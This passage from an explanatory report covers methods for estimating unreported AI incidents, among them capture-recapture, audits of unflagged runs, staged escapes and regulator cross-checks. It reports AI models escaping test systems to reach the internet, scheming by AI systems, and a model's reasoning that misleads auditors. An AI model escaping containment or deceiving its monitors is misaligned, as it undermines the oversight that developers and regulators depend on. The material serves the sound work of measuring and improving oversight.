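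That is close to the 1% midpoint for break-ins in California, but the match is mostly a coincidence. The study counted only incidents that were already public, so the 1.7% doesn't account for those that nobody noticed. The study also covers only companies registered with the securities regulator, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. In both cases, though, most incidents fall below the reporting threshold. A single misleading answer from a Google product, for example, is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's investors.

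Companies warned of a general type of risk more often than they reported a specific incident. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident or did so in its next filing. The share was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and 2% for harms to society, such as disinformation. A single completeness rate for all AI incidents would hide these differences.

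Other sources agree that records are incomplete but don't say by how much. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that its news-based collection probably holds only a subset of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats counts from public databases as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which uses posts from the social network X, concludes that the true rate of scheming by AI systems is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that it is impossible to determine how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

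### Estimating what two lists both miss

Capture-recapture can estimate a total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count wild animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population.

For incidents, the two catches could be a regulator's files and a list compiled from the press. Let n1 be the number of incidents on the first list, n2 the number on the second and m the number on both. Chapman's formula, which corrects a bias that arises when the overlap is small, is:

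estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose a regulator has 59 incidents on file, journalists have found 39, and 11 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 − 1 = 199. The lists contain 87 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither, and the regulator has about 30% of the total.

The method has worked on real official and press lists. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared death certificates for 2015 with the Guardian's list of people killed by US police, compiled from news reports. The study found 487 deaths on both lists, 36 only in the official data and 599 only on the Guardian's list. It estimated a total of 1,166 deaths, of which the official data had captured 45% and the Guardian's list 93%.

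The press probably won't cover AI incidents as completely as it covers killings by police, which leave a body and usually make the local news. Official data missed many of these killings mainly because the coroner or medical examiner hadn't mentioned the police on the death certificate. A doctor who treats an overdose could just as easily fail to mention that a chatbot was involved.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other, and that all incidents have the same chance of being found. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI. Spectacular incidents attract both reporters and lawyers, and a press story can prompt a company to file a report. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls cases "precaptured" when they reach one list through the other, so their presence on both lists gives no information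 about the total.

Suppose that, in the invented example, press stories lead companies to file 11 more incidents. The regulator now has 70, of which 22 are on both lists, and the formula gives a total of about 122 instead of 199. The regulator appears to have 57% of all incidents when it really has 35%. OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the German wiki may be a real case of this, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the report's date.

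The estimated total can also be too high if companies that file confidentially keep their incidents out of the news, because that shrinks the overlap.

A third list doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Jones and colleagues combined English records of drug treatment, arrests and probation to estimate the number of people with serious drug problems. Four different statistical models fitted the records perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. To choose between the models, the researchers needed to know how people moved from one list to another, and the counts didn't include that information.

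Journalists have almost no chance of finding silent escapes unless an employee talks, so the overlap between the press list and the regulator's list can't be used to estimate how many there are.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic searched its records twice. The first search found three break-ins, and the later scan of 481 million transcripts found those three and one more. The formula then gives 4 × 5 / 4 − 1 = 4 break-ins in total, which, taken at face value, suggests that Anthropic has found them all.

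This total deserves little weight. When a second search finds every incident the first did, Chapman's formula returns the number found in the second search, regardless of how many incidents both missed, so it would have given 4 here even if there had been 50.

The searches weren't independent either, since Anthropic designed the larger scan knowing about all four break-ins, and both searches looked for models that had reached the internet. The fourth incident also violates the assumption that each incident was equally likely to be found, because the first search didn't cover the transcripts that contained it.

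Even a perfect count would cover only one company's records. Anthropic notes that its assessment leaves out an incident AISI reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Incidents in the systems of outside testers or customers may not appear in the developer's logs.

### Measuring instead of guessing

A regulator with access to logs could replace much of this judgement with data. The most direct method is to audit a random sample of the runs that a developer's monitors did not flag. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) does this with police crash reports. It uses software to look for harm to pregnant women and unborn children, and checks reports the software did not flag because there is no second list of cases to compare with.

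Suppose a developer carries out a million test runs in a year. Its monitors flag 10,000, and staff confirm 40 incidents among them. An auditor reads a random 5,000 of the other 990,000 runs and finds two more incidents. At that rate, the developer would have missed about 396 incidents and noticed about 9% of the total. Because this estimate relies on only two cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 45%.

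Random audits can easily miss rare events. In Anthropic's first search, about one run in 23,500 involved a break-in. At that rate, an auditor would need to read about 70,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each contained between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an AI would have to do most of the reading. Auditors could sample more heavily from risky runs, such as hacking tests with a possible route to the internet, then adjust the totals to account for the uneven sampling. They would also need to check the AI's findings, because the audited model's written reasoning can mislead the AI.

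An audit also depends on complete logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether capture-recapture could count actions missing from AI agents' logs. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions and shut down the software that carried two of the logs, so both lost records in the same outage. Theodoro excluded 23 of 300 runs for technical faults. When the estimate combined the two logs with a separate record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run, its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the remaining 277 runs, compared with 10 when it used the two logs alone.

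The method could also fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end record couldn't show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was almost as narrow as before. An inspector therefore needs at least one record that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the developer's logs, such as network traffic held by another company.

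*Planted incidents* would test more of the reporting process. An outside auditor could stage harmless escapes inside a developer's test systems without telling the monitoring team, then check which ones staff notice, how they classify them and whether a report reaches the regulator. The regulator would know to discard these reports. If staff caught 40 of 50 escapes, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of 67% to 89%. Anthropic has built simulations of parts of its own incidents, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted systems. An auditor could adapt these, but would also need unfamiliar cases.

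The judgement step is easier to test. A regulator could send every developer the same ten invented cases and ask which ones it would report. If the developers' answers differed widely, the regulator would learn that the definition is unclear before anyone had to apply it to a real incident.

A regulator could check how many incidents developers report by inviting organisations to report suspected intrusions by AI agents, then looking for the developer's own report of each one. If victims reported 30 confirmed intrusions and developers had already filed reports on 18 of them, the filing rate for that group would be 60%. The rate across all intrusions would probably be lower if victims had reported only the most conspicuous cases. The regulator should count only reports that developers filed before they learned of the complaint. It would have to warn developers promptly about attacks in progress,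 so it would need to record exactly when it passed on each complaint.

If California, New York and Illinois can compare their files, they would be able to identify a developer that reported an incident to one state but not another. But the same compliance team will usually write all three reports, so close agreement between the files would not be evidence that they are complete.
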